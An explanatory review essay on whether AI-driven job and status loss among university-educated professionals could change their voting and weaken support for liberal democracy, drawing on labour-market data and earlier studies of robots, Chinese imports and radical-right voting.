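# Job Loss and Loss of Status among Educated Professionals: Effects on Voting and on Support for Liberal Democracy

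## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Since the 1980s, machines, computers and imported goods have replaced much of the work that industrial workers did in rich democracies. Many of those workers, and many of the regions where they lived, then turned away from established parties, often towards radical-right parties, which combine nationalism, opposition to immigration and usually populism. Many studies link the two developments. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects a different group, because language models now draft contracts, write software and analyse accounts, work that people go to university to learn. The question is whether graduates who lose such work, or the esteem that came with it, would also change how they vote. It is also whether some of them would stop supporting liberal democracy, meaning competitive elections together with courts, a free press, minority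 rights and limits on those in power.

The strongest argument that job loss among educated professionals would threaten liberal democracy starts from the jobs they hold. Factory workers who gave up on the established parties took their votes elsewhere. Lawyers, officials, journalists and teachers also run the courts, ministries, newsrooms and schools that liberal democracy depends on, so if they became disaffected it could lose staff as well as voters. Turchin, in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, argues that AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise against a government. Workers without such leaders, in his account, could do little more than vote for populists. He regards recent law graduates as the greatest danger to stability in the United States. An essayist in UnHerd (2026) makes a similar point about journalists, lawyers and policy staff,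 calling them "the ones who produce political legitimacy itself". Mounk (2027), a political scientist, has a book on the collapse of skilled work due in May of that year. According to its publisher's summary, he argues from history that elites shared power because they needed the support of a rising middle class, so democracy weakens when that class does.

There are good reasons for doubt. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, argues that anxiety about AI was already widespread among Americans but that a backlash, which would include concrete demands for punitive policies, had not yet begun. It also argues that graduates may not be the main losers, because complex jobs combine many tasks, and a job with one task that resists automation may survive when a simpler job does not.

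Evidence on graduates themselves also counts against the claim. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022), in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and found that investment in digital technology raised the wages of those with middle and high levels of education. These workers also became more likely to vote, to back the party in government and to back the Conservatives. The three researchers call them a "stabilizing force". The finding gives some support to both sides, because it shows that technology at work can change skilled people's politics, but shows this only for people who gained. Losses would not necessarily push them equally far in the other direction.

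### Who could lose, and what

*Educated professionals* are people with a university degree in work that rests on certified knowledge, such as law, engineering, teaching, finance and software. The term includes a hospital pharmacist but not a history graduate who drives a delivery van. Surveys rarely make this distinction so clearly. In *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, Knotz (2025) had to count everyone who had completed tertiary education, including graduates like the van driver, because his survey recorded occupations only in very broad groups.

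*Displacement* is the loss of a job, tasks, pay or entry-level openings because a technology does the work. Suppose a law firm keeps all its staff but hires four trainees a year instead of ten because software now reviews the documents. No count of layoffs will include the six people it did not hire. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that AI will change the value of human expertise as well as the number of jobs. A translator who now corrects machine drafts at half the old rate of pay still has a job but has lost tasks and pay.

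*Exposure* is the degree to which a technology could perform the tasks done in an occupation or region, whether or not anyone has lost work. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites an index by the AI company Anthropic that ranks computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers as the most exposed and shows almost no exposure among cooks and bartenders. High exposure does not always harm workers. Economists distinguish a displacement effect, when machines take over tasks that people did, from a productivity effect, when machines take over the dull part of a job and make the rest more valuable. Because of the productivity effect, a highly exposed accountant can end up better paid.

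*Perceived risk* is a person's own estimate of the chance of losing work to technology. Knotz's respondents judged how likely it was that a robot, software, an algorithm or AI would replace their job within five years. About a third of both graduates and non-graduates thought it likely or very likely. They answered in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

*Status* is the social esteem a person believes his or her position carries. It usually rises and falls with income, but not always. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, describes a worker who keeps a job that AI has changed, receives government compensation, and still feels a loss of standing. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India and classed 17% of workers as driven mainly by recognition and prestige, against 26% who worked mainly for pay. The status-driven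 workers would leave their jobs for a smaller guaranteed income than any other group, a median of 60% of salary, compared with 70% for those who worked for pay. This is hard to reconcile with simple accounts of status loss. More than half of the status-driven said they would then start a business, look for another job or take up other formal work, and Jacobs suggests that they expected to win recognition elsewhere. If so, a professional who loses one prestigious post may recover, but recovery would be harder for someone whose whole field is losing its standing.

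*Relative deprivation* is the sense of having less than one expected, or less than a comparison group has, whatever one's absolute position. Starting salaries for American law graduates show how it can arise. According to figures for 2020 that Turchin uses, about half of the reported salaries clustered around $60,000 and about a quarter around $190,000, with almost none in between. A graduate in the lower cluster is not poor, but has the same degree as people who earn three times as much, and may have borrowed as much to get it.

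### What might change

Suppose an accountant's firm has automated half of her department. She may now want a tax on automation, which is a *policy preference*. She may vote against the government, which is *vote choice*. She may tell a pollster that democracy in her country works badly, which indicates low *satisfaction with democracy*. And she may still insist that the government obey the courts and leave office when it loses an election, which reflects *commitment to democratic rules*, the view that elections, courts and rights should bind everyone, including one's own side. Each can change without the others, but evidence about one is often presented as if it settled another.

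The standard distinction between kinds of political support comes from the political scientist David Easton, who defended it in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). People give *specific support* to leaders and policies whose results they like, and withdraw it when they are disappointed. *Diffuse support* is a more durable attachment to the system itself. In Arzheimer's account of the scheme, in *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes*, it consists of a belief that the system is legitimate and a general trust in it. Easton called it a "reservoir" of goodwill that a system can draw on while its current leaders are unpopular. Writing just after Watergate, he worried that some Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents. The two attitudes are worded almost alike, but distrust of one president is ordinary politics, while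 distrust of all presidents can endanger a regime. Satisfaction with democracy falls between specific and diffuse support, since it is a judgement of how well the system performs.

Recent evidence suggests that dissatisfaction with a government can spread to deeper political attitudes. In *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, Menzner and Schweizer (2026) analysed 29 waves of a German survey that followed the same people from October 2016 to October 2024. Opinions of the government swung widely while more basic attitudes held steadier, as Easton would have expected. But all eight measures, from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship, lay along a single scale. A change in almost any one of them tended to precede changes in the others, in no fixed order. When satisfaction fell, people who had been content beforehand were not much better protected against declines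 in their other attitudes. Germany is only one country, and its history is unusual, but these results mean that falling satisfaction can serve as a warning about deeper attitudes, though not as a measure of them. The usual survey questions also distinguish poorly between people whose support is already very low, the group in which any real rejection of democracy would appear.

Votes for populist parties are also an uncertain measure of opposition to liberal democracy. A populist party, which may be of the left or the right, sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Someone may vote for one because of immigration, pensions or irritation with the government, and may see that vote as a normal part of democracy. The way researchers classify parties also affects what their results mean. Knotz counted the US Republican Party as populist right and the British Conservatives as mainstream right.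 He reports that coding the two parties in other ways left his results essentially unchanged, but under his coding an American who has voted Republican since the 1980s counts as a supporter of the populist right, whatever they think of judges and elections. Voters can also vote for a mainstream party that undermines the courts. To learn whether people reject democratic rules, researchers have to ask about the rules or observe what people accept when their own side breaks them.

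### From technology to institutions

The claim that AI will turn professionals against liberal democracy is a chain of five steps:

1. AI takes over work that professionals used to do.
2. Some professionals lose jobs, pay, openings or status, or come to expect that they will.
3. The loss changes how they see the economy, the government or the political system.
4. Their new attitudes change their votes, or keep them at home on election day.
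5. The resulting governments weaken courts, the press, minority rights or fair elections.

Evidence for one step does not establish the next. AI can take over tasks without leaving professionals worse off if the productivity effect is large enough. As recently as 2021, in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix expected AI to divide owners of capital and highly skilled workers from everyone else, which would put professionals among the winners. He thought growth and capable democratic governments might soften the political effects.

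Loss, where it occurs, has no single political result. Gallego and colleagues list four possible responses: moving left in search of redistribution, voting against whoever is in office, voting for an anti-system party of the right, and not voting. A review of earlier research that they cite found cases of all four but little to explain why one occurs rather than another. The response also depends on which parties are available. Henry Olsen, writing in March 2026 and quoted in *Technological disruption makes for strange bedfellows*, expects displaced white-collar workers to react as blue-collar workers did, with perhaps more of them choosing the populist left. Populist gains do not necessarily weaken liberal democracy, since a populist party that wins seats may join a coalition and leave the courts alone.

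Two things complicate this chain. First, professionals might affect institutions without voting differently, for instance if officials and lawyers stop resisting a government that breaks the rules. The argument about "legitimacy" depends on this possibility, which voting data cannot test. Second, people who have lost nothing may react to the losses of others. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* draws on research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the economy by the fortunes of people like themselves. A retired engineer may change his vote because his daughter cannot find a first job, even though automation never threatened his own income.

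### What different studies can prove

Most of the available evidence on professionals comes from *cross-sectional surveys*, in which researchers question each person only once. Knotz used data on 23,420 economically active respondents in 27 countries to compare graduates who feared for their jobs with graduates who did not, adjusting for age, income, industry and other differences. He could not establish whether the fear or the political views came first. A person who already distrusts the establishment may be quicker to believe that a machine will take his job. Jacobs has the same problem. Workers in his survey who thought AI was likely to automate their jobs would accept less money to leave them, but he notes that general pessimism could explain both answers.

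*Panels* partly solve this by following the same people over several years, so that researchers can compare each person with his or her earlier self. Anything fixed about the person, such as upbringing, drops out of the comparison. Gallego and colleagues combined a British panel with yearly figures on the digital equipment in each industry to see whether workers' politics shifted as their own industry digitalised. A panel cannot separate the effects of the technology from those of an event that happens at the same time, such as a recession that hits the same industries. Few panels are large enough to contain many lawyers or programmers who have lost work to AI.

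In an *experiment*, researchers randomly assign people to different conditions, for instance by giving some of them a news story about AI replacing analysts. Because the assignment is random, a difference in their answers can be attributed to the story. But reading a story is very different from spending a year having job applications rejected, so experiments are better suited to finding out how people respond to a description than to the experience itself. For example, a survey experiment with 4,000 Americans in *Technological Change, University Education, and Welfare State Preferences (TECHPER)* showed that people are less willing to give welfare support to the university-educated, which may affect how governments treat displaced professionals.

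*Regional studies* compare places. Many of them, including much of the research on robots and trade, use a *shift-share design*, which measures a region's shock by combining its earlier mix of industries with changes in those industries elsewhere. If call centres shed staff across the country, a town that had many of them in 2010 should suffer more than a town that had few, and the researcher can check whether its votes also changed more. The method yields a causal estimate only if the towns did not differ in some other way that was already moving their votes. It covers real losses and real elections, and it captures the reactions of neighbours and parents as well as those of the people who lost work, so it cannot identify who changed sides. A swing to the radical right in a city full of banks might come from redundant analysts or from café owners who lost them as customers.

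The most direct answer would come from a panel survey that followed professionals from before AI took over part of their work until several years afterwards, and that separately recorded their votes, their satisfaction with democracy and their commitment to its rules. In the meantime, evidence from industrial workers, earlier crises of the professions and surveys about AI can each test part of the causal chain.

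## Are educated professionals losing work to AI?

Employment records make it easier to check whether professionals are losing work to AI than whether such losses affect their politics. By late 2026, the records showed fewer openings for young people in occupations exposed to AI, at least in the United States and France, but few signs that employers were dismissing established professionals. Economists still dispute whether AI caused the decline in openings. Many more graduates fear losing their jobs to technology than appear to have lost them to it.

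### How researchers score exposure

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, built one of the most widely used indexes of exposure. They began with ten applications in which AI was improving, among them reading comprehension, language modelling, translation, image recognition and strategy games. They also took a list of 52 human abilities from O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations. The list includes written comprehension, deductive reasoning, finger dexterity and trunk strength. They then asked online workers whether each application was related to, or could be used for, each ability. Written comprehension had links to many applications and so received a high score, while trunk strength received a low one. An occupation's exposure is the average score of the abilities it requires, with more weight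 on those that matter most in the job:

occupation's exposure = sum of (ability's score × prevalence × importance) ÷ sum of (prevalence × importance)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that written comprehension scores 6 and trunk strength scores 1. An accountant's job would score about 5.8 if written comprehension had twenty times the weight of trunk strength, while a roofer's would score about 1.8 if trunk strength had five times the weight of written comprehension. In the real index, financial examiners, actuaries, accountants and judges are near the top, and dancers and roofers' helpers are near the bottom.

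The index measures overlap between what AI does and what a worker does, and Felten and colleagues left open whether the overlap helps or harms the worker. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis 2026) describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which professionals who had ChatGPT finished writing tasks in roughly 40% less time and wrote better, with the weakest writers improving most. Whether writers lose their jobs because of such gains depends largely on demand. If clients order many more reports because they are cheaper, a firm may need as many writers as before.

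Earlier research on automation used a different measure, which rated professionals as safe. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked whether a job consisted of *routine* tasks, meaning tasks whose rules a programmer could write down. Bookkeeping and assembly work scored high, so the risk fell mainly on people in the middle of the pay scale. Law, management and engineering involved judgement and new problems, and economists expected computers to make these workers more productive. Language models weakened this protection because they learn from examples. No programmer could write out the rules for a good letter of legal advice, but a model can learn from thousands of such letters. Scores for generative AI therefore tend to be highest in well-paid occupations that employ many graduates. Studies that link routine work to voting reveal little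 about the professionals now at risk, because those studies counted professionals as winners.

The newer scores still disagree about particular professions. Eloundou and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated individual job tasks by whether a language model could greatly reduce the time they take. Their scores place lawyers among the less exposed of the people who can work from home, while Felten and colleagues put judges and judicial clerks near the top. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks also score high, but few of them are educated professionals in the sense meant here. Employment figures for "exposed occupations" therefore cover both professional and clerical work.

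### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed employment figures. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and compares workers of different ages within each group.

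Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). This is the headline figure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report, and about half of it comes from growth in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. At ages 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

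Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, and among young workers it fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Young analysts who already had jobs mostly kept them, while graduates a year or two behind them found fewer openings.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces *codified* knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, more easily than *tacit* knowledge, which they acquire through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. The researchers also used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate uses that hand a task over to AI from uses in which a person works through the task with it. Employment of the youngest workers was about 10% lower for each standard deviation by which an occupation leaned towards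 handing tasks over. They found no such decline where people mostly worked with AI.

None of this proves that AI caused the shortfall, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress. Education poses the most serious problem for any claim about graduates. When the researchers adjusted for the share of degree-holders in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9, and in a second sample it was no longer statistically significant. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment declined overall, and exposure made less difference than in the main results. The payroll data cannot distinguish between two possible explanations. AI may be reducing demand for what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Or something else may have harmed young graduates, such as disrupted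 schooling during the pandemic.

Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, then began to decline relative to others before ChatGPT's release, which makes AI's effect harder to isolate. But the boom had unwound by November 2022, and employment for young workers in exposed jobs continued to fall behind for more than three years, which a return to normal alone would not explain.

Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. According to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking economies between 2017 and 2025. Once they accounted for how much people in an occupation could work from home, the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as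 closely as they could with their payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two teams used different records and defined "junior" differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age, so both results may be accurate for their own data.

ADP's clients may also not represent the country well, since few of them are small firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, where both had a gap of more than 20 points. In education, health and public administration, young workers in exposed jobs did better than others in the official survey. Some of the difference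 between the sources may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, but any damage to young professionals' prospects is probably greater in finance or software than in schools and hospitals.

Administrative records also support part of the finding. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) uses US Census Bureau data on hiring by industry and state. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of early-career workers fell by 12% in the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The main cause was again a drop in hiring. Because Tucker compared industries, she could not distinguish a bank's trainee analysts from its tellers.

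### France and Canada

Evidence from France points in the same direction but shows little sign of lower employment overall. The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, an October 2026 analysis, found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI could most easily perform or assist the work. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. The comparison cannot establish that AI caused the fall in permanent hiring, which could partly reflect greater use of temporary contracts.

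Canadian evidence is less consistent. A Statistics Canada study published in November 2026, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider problem in the labour market. An earlier Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people without a bachelor's degree than for those with one, the reverse of what one would expect if AI were mainly displacing graduates. The study could not separate the effects of AI from those of older trends, the recovery after the pandemic or trade tensions.

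Researchers at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in occupations more exposed to AI had a harder time finding work than those in less exposed occupations. The estimated gap between the highest and lowest levels of exposure widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025, The Logic reported. More and less exposed workers lost or left jobs at almost the same rate. The researchers called these early signals and did not attribute them to AI alone.

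Caution about blaming AI is reasonable, since weak hiring has also affected young Canadians who are too young to be professionals. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, calculated that weak hiring accounted for more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment, with the damage concentrated among people aged 15 to 19. A general slump in hiring would hurt new graduates too, and anyone looking only at graduates could easily mistake it for an effect of AI.

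### Are established professionals losing their jobs?

Evidence of dismissals is much thinner than evidence of reduced hiring. The main American exception is Hyman and colleagues' *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026), which Brynjolfsson and colleagues report found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among workers exposed to AI who have college degrees. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), notes that the first redundancies that firms blamed on AI were mainly in finance and information technology (IT). It adds that some employers used AI as a cover for redundancies they made for other reasons. Counting companies' announcements can therefore overstate the number of people AI has displaced.

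Professionals could also lose pay or tasks while keeping their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed workers, but their data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of the income of many bankers and software engineers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard matched survey answers to official records and found that adopting chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours over two years, though workers' tasks changed. Bloom and Makridis cite another study that found modest gains in US employment and wages through 2024. The averages in the Danish and US studies could hide losses in a few occupations, and neither study extends to 2026.

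Whether employers dismiss workers or hire fewer of them matters for the politics of job loss. Dismissed industrial workers lost jobs they already had, often in middle age and in towns where their neighbours were losing the same jobs. Most of the people AI may be harming now are recent graduates who never got the job they trained for. They have no former employer to blame and may be scattered across many cities. Many will find lesser work, so their case is closer to relative deprivation than to ordinary unemployment.

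### How worried are graduates?

Workers who expect to lose their jobs may change their vote, or their opinion of democracy, before that happens. In *Bankers are afraid of technology now*, Knotz, Ugarte Montero and colleagues (2024) analysed an online survey that the OECD ran in 25 countries in 2020. Respondents answered the same question as in the 2022 survey that Knotz used in his later study. About 32% of graduates thought it likely or very likely that technology would replace their job in the next five years, compared with about 38% of people without a degree. Education ranked fourteenth among the twenty characteristics used to predict this fear.

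To learn which graduates were worried, they used a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random selection of characteristics. They then gave everyone the same value for one characteristic and recorded how the average predicted risk changed. Placing all graduates in manufacturing raised it by 4.2 percentage points, placing them in finance and insurance raised it by 3.9, and placing them in IT raised it by about 3.2. Education and health care lowered it by less than a point. Bankers and IT staff were thus about as worried as workers in sectors that machines had been changing for decades, although most people in finance and IT have degrees.

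The researchers attribute this pattern to AI because economists rate finance and IT as highly exposed. Their survey does not test that explanation directly. Respondents gave one answer covering robots, ordinary software and AI, two years before ChatGPT was released, so a bank employee may have been thinking of online banking. The differences between sectors are also modest, and smaller than some differences between countries. For example, assuming that everyone lived in the United States raised the predicted risk by 5 points.

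The figure for graduates also overstates how worried professionals were. Graduates in clerical jobs had a predicted risk about 5 points above the average, while those in professional jobs were slightly below it. Some of the fear therefore came from graduates without professional jobs.

Other surveys found very different levels of worry. Gallup asked workers in its Workforce Panel, a representative sample of US adults, how likely technology or AI was to eliminate their job within five years. Bloom and Makridis found that only 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought it somewhat or very likely, even though 57% of the Democrats had degrees and only 30% of the Republicans did. These figures may differ from the OECD's because of the samples or the wording, since the OECD also asked about "job opportunities", which people can lose without being dismissed. Questions about jobs in general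 produce much higher figures. DG Trésor cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

Even the lowest of these figures is far higher than the measured losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. If AI caused the entire gap between these exposed workers and their peers, the missing jobs would amount to about 1% of employment in the sample. In the Gallup panel, 13% to 14% of American workers expected to lose their own jobs. The OECD's respondents were forecasting the years up to 2025. American graduates were among the most worried, but US payroll records to June 2026 show no widespread displacement.

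The Gallup forecasts run to about 2030 and may prove more accurate, because AI has improved greatly since 2020. Employers also expect modest further losses. Genre and Parpais analysed answers from some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. They report that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and that firms expected a "moderately negative" effect on employment over three years. Young graduates have more reason for concern than their older colleagues, and they were already more worried in 2020. In the OECD data, predicted fear among graduates was nearly 4 points higher at ages 18 to 24 than at ages 55 to 64.

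## How did displaced industrial workers vote?

In Western Europe, regions where industry adopted more robots or faced more competition from Chinese imports voted more for the radical right. In the United States, such places moved towards the Republicans. Most estimates put the difference between heavily and lightly affected places at one or two percentage points of the vote. A shift of that size can decide a close election, but most support for populists has other sources.

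The evidence on industrial workers resembles the early evidence on AI in one respect. Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, review a German study by Dauth and colleagues, which found that workers already in manufacturing kept their jobs when firms introduced robots, though their wages suffered. Firms also hired fewer young people. American workers fared worse, and another study in the review found that six in ten of those displaced by robots left the labour force.

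### Measuring a region's exposure to robots

No official record links a person's vote to the robot that took his job, so most researchers compare places. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts the robots in each country and industry but not in each town. The shift-share design gets round this by assuming that robots spread through an industry at the same pace wherever its factories are. Most voting studies use a version that the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo developed:

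region's exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's earlier share of the region's jobs × growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

This example of two regions uses invented numbers. In region A, 30% of workers made cars before the robots arrived and 10% processed food. In region B, 5% made cars and 20% processed food. Everyone else worked in services, which used no robots. Over the next few years, the car industry added 20 robots per thousand workers nationwide, and the food industry added 2.

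Region A: (0.30 × 20) + (0.10 × 2) = 6.2 robots per thousand workers

Region B: (0.05 × 20) + (0.20 × 2) = 1.4 robots per thousand workers

Suppose the radical right gained 6 points in region A and 3.6 points in region B. The gap in gains is 2.4 points and the gap in exposure is 4.8 robots per thousand workers, so each extra robot per thousand workers is associated with an extra half-point gain for the radical right. Anything that moved both regions equally, such as a national scandal, doesn't affect the gap. The job shares have to be from before the robots arrived, because otherwise a town that had already lost its car workers to robots would look unexposed.

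Like any shift-share estimate, this one is causal only if the radical right's vote would have changed equally in both regions without the robots. If the radical right had gained 2.4 points more in region A than in region B at every earlier election, the robots would explain none of that gap. Cheap imports or the decline of trade unions may also have hurt car workers in the same years. Firms install more robots in good times, when voters may be happier with the established parties, so the estimate may understate the robots' political effect.

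The usual remedy is an *instrument*, a substitute measure that local conditions cannot influence. For example, a researcher can use the average growth in robots among carmakers in other countries instead of the number of robots that French carmakers bought. Politics in northern France does not affect how many robots a Swedish factory buys. But this kind of instrument does not remove shocks that hit an industry everywhere at once, such as a worldwide slump in car sales.

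Gallego and Kurer point out that car factories hold more than 70% of the robots that the federation tracks, and they advise reading robot studies as case studies of that industry. A comparison of hundreds of regions may therefore largely be a comparison of places that made many cars with places that made few.

The same method has been used to estimate the number of jobs lost to Chinese imports. According to a critique published by AEI, a Washington think tank, these estimates tend to fall by more than half once researchers correct problems in the original analysis. The critique does not address voting, but if fewer jobs were lost than first thought, it is harder to explain the estimated effects on voting by job losses alone.

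### Robots and the radical right in Western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, applied the formula to 83 national elections in 14 countries between 1993 and 2016. They compared regions only with others in the same country at the same election, and used robot adoption in other countries as their instrument. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, the radical right's vote share was 1.8 percentage points higher, compared with an average share of 5.7%. Without the instrument, the estimate was less than half as large, as one would expect if firms buy robots in good economic times.

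Automation can create winners and losers in the same region, and their votes may cancel out in the regional total. For example, the engineer who programs a robot may live near the welder it replaced. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore estimated exposure to robots for individual voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not base these estimates on people's current jobs, because a displaced welder who now cleans a restaurant would be counted as unexposed even though he lost out from automation.

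The researchers estimated what each person would probably have done for a living before robots were introduced. From employment patterns in the early 1990s, they calculated the chance that someone of a given age, sex and education in a given region would hold each occupation. They multiplied each chance by a score for how easily machines could do that occupation, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the pace of robot adoption in the country to get the person's exposure. According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th percentile, in a sample where average support was around 5%.

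This score is partly based on education, and people with less schooling may favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. In the 2019 paper, the estimated effect fell by about a quarter but remained clear after the researchers adjusted for occupational class, answers to 21 questions about what matters in life, and views on gay rights. The adjustment may remove too much of the effect, because losing a good job could itself make people more traditional. The score also provides little evidence about professionals. It compares people whose backgrounds once led to factory work with people whose backgrounds led elsewhere, and very few graduates of that period lost work to an industrial robot.

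### Robots and the 2016 American election

Donald Trump, the Republican candidate for president in 2016, promised to bring back factory jobs and barely mentioned technology. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether the spread of robots nevertheless increased his vote. They used the shift-share formula to measure how fast robots spread between 2011 and 2015 in 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work. They compared the Republican share of the two-party vote in 2012 and 2016 in each of 3,108 counties.

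A county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots had gained 0.66 more robots per thousand workers than a county at the 25th. Trump improved on the previous Republican result by about 1.3 points more in the county with more robots. But counties with many robots also had fewer graduates and higher unemployment, and were more often rural. After Frey and colleagues adjusted for such differences, manufacturing and trade, and compared only counties in the same state, the gap shrank to about 0.4 points.

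Frey and colleagues preferred a larger estimate of about 0.9 points, which they obtained by calculating exposure from each area's industries in 1980, long before the robots they were studying. This guards against recent local changes that might affect both robot use and votes, but not against other troubles in the same American industries, because it still relies on American robot figures. They also tried European robot figures, which would have helped with that problem, but with all the adjustments in place these predicted American exposure too weakly to be useful. The resulting estimate had a standard error almost as large as the estimate.

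Frey and colleagues' paper is best known for estimating that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260, if exposure to robots had grown 95% less. She would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote, a few hundred ballots out of about six million. If exposure had grown 75% less, Trump would have kept Pennsylvania and won. With the smaller estimate of 0.4 points, the same calculation moves only Michigan to Clinton, and Trump still wins. There is therefore much better evidence that robots increased Trump's vote than that they decided the election.

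### Chinese imports

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues studied how American areas voted as their industries faced growing competition from Chinese imports. Their measure of exposure is built like the one for robots, but uses the growth of Chinese imports in each industry instead of the growth of robots. To exclude the effects of changes in American demand, they used only the growth that came from China's rising ability to export.

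In presidential elections, a county at the 75th percentile of trade exposure moved about 1 point further towards the Republicans than a county at the 25th, both from 2000 to 2008 and from 2000 to 2016. Both estimates narrowly miss the usual threshold of statistical significance. The direction also depends on the period. Che and colleagues pooled the elections from 1992 to 2008 and found that trade exposure hurt Republican presidential candidates.

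Exposure changed who won seats in Congress more than it changed the vote. Its effect on the Republican share of the vote in congressional elections was small, and in some years negative, but by 2016 a district at the 75th percentile of exposure had become about 13 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican than a district at the 25th. Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where extra votes win seats, while Democrats gained them in uncompetitive districts and won no additional seats there. Most of the politicians who lost seats were moderate Democrats.

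In counties where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, the shift was to the left. Trade exposure raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by about 21 percentage points, again mainly in place of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues describe their evidence of a political realignment as "strong though not definitive". They divided the data by race after seeing a racial divide in opinion polls, so the results for particular groups are more likely than the overall result to be due to chance.

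In Western Europe, Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The trade origins of economic nationalism*, found a more uniform move to the right. They used the same kind of measure for 15 countries between 1988 and 2007, with Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument. Support rose for nationalist parties generally and for the radical right in particular. Stanig gave the Front National in France and the League in Italy as examples in an interview reported by Dolan (2022) in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*.

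*Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), by the same two researchers, examines the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union. The Leave vote was higher in regions where Chinese competition had grown more. Neither the total number of immigrants in a region nor their rate of arrival predicted a higher Leave vote, but immigration from countries that had recently joined the EU did. Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, treats the study as a standard example of an economic trigger for populism, in contrast to explanations that start from immigration. However, a vote to leave the EU differs from a vote for a populist party, and many Leave voters still supported the Conservatives or Labour.

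Both European studies also found that people responded to what happened in their region as well as to their own circumstances. People in secure jobs shifted politically in the same direction as their more vulnerable neighbours. So some graduates have already reacted to industrial decline because they lived in places that suffered it.

### Did the people who lost their jobs change their votes?

Layoff notices track individual job losses more closely than regional exposure does. Swedish employers must notify the public employment service before laying off five or more people. Dehdari (2022), in *Economic Distress and Support for Radical Right Parties*, matched these notices to election results and estimated that each notice to a low-skilled worker born in Sweden added between 0.17 and 0.45 votes for the Sweden Democrats, the country's radical-right party. Some of those votes probably came from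 the workers' colleagues, relatives and neighbours.

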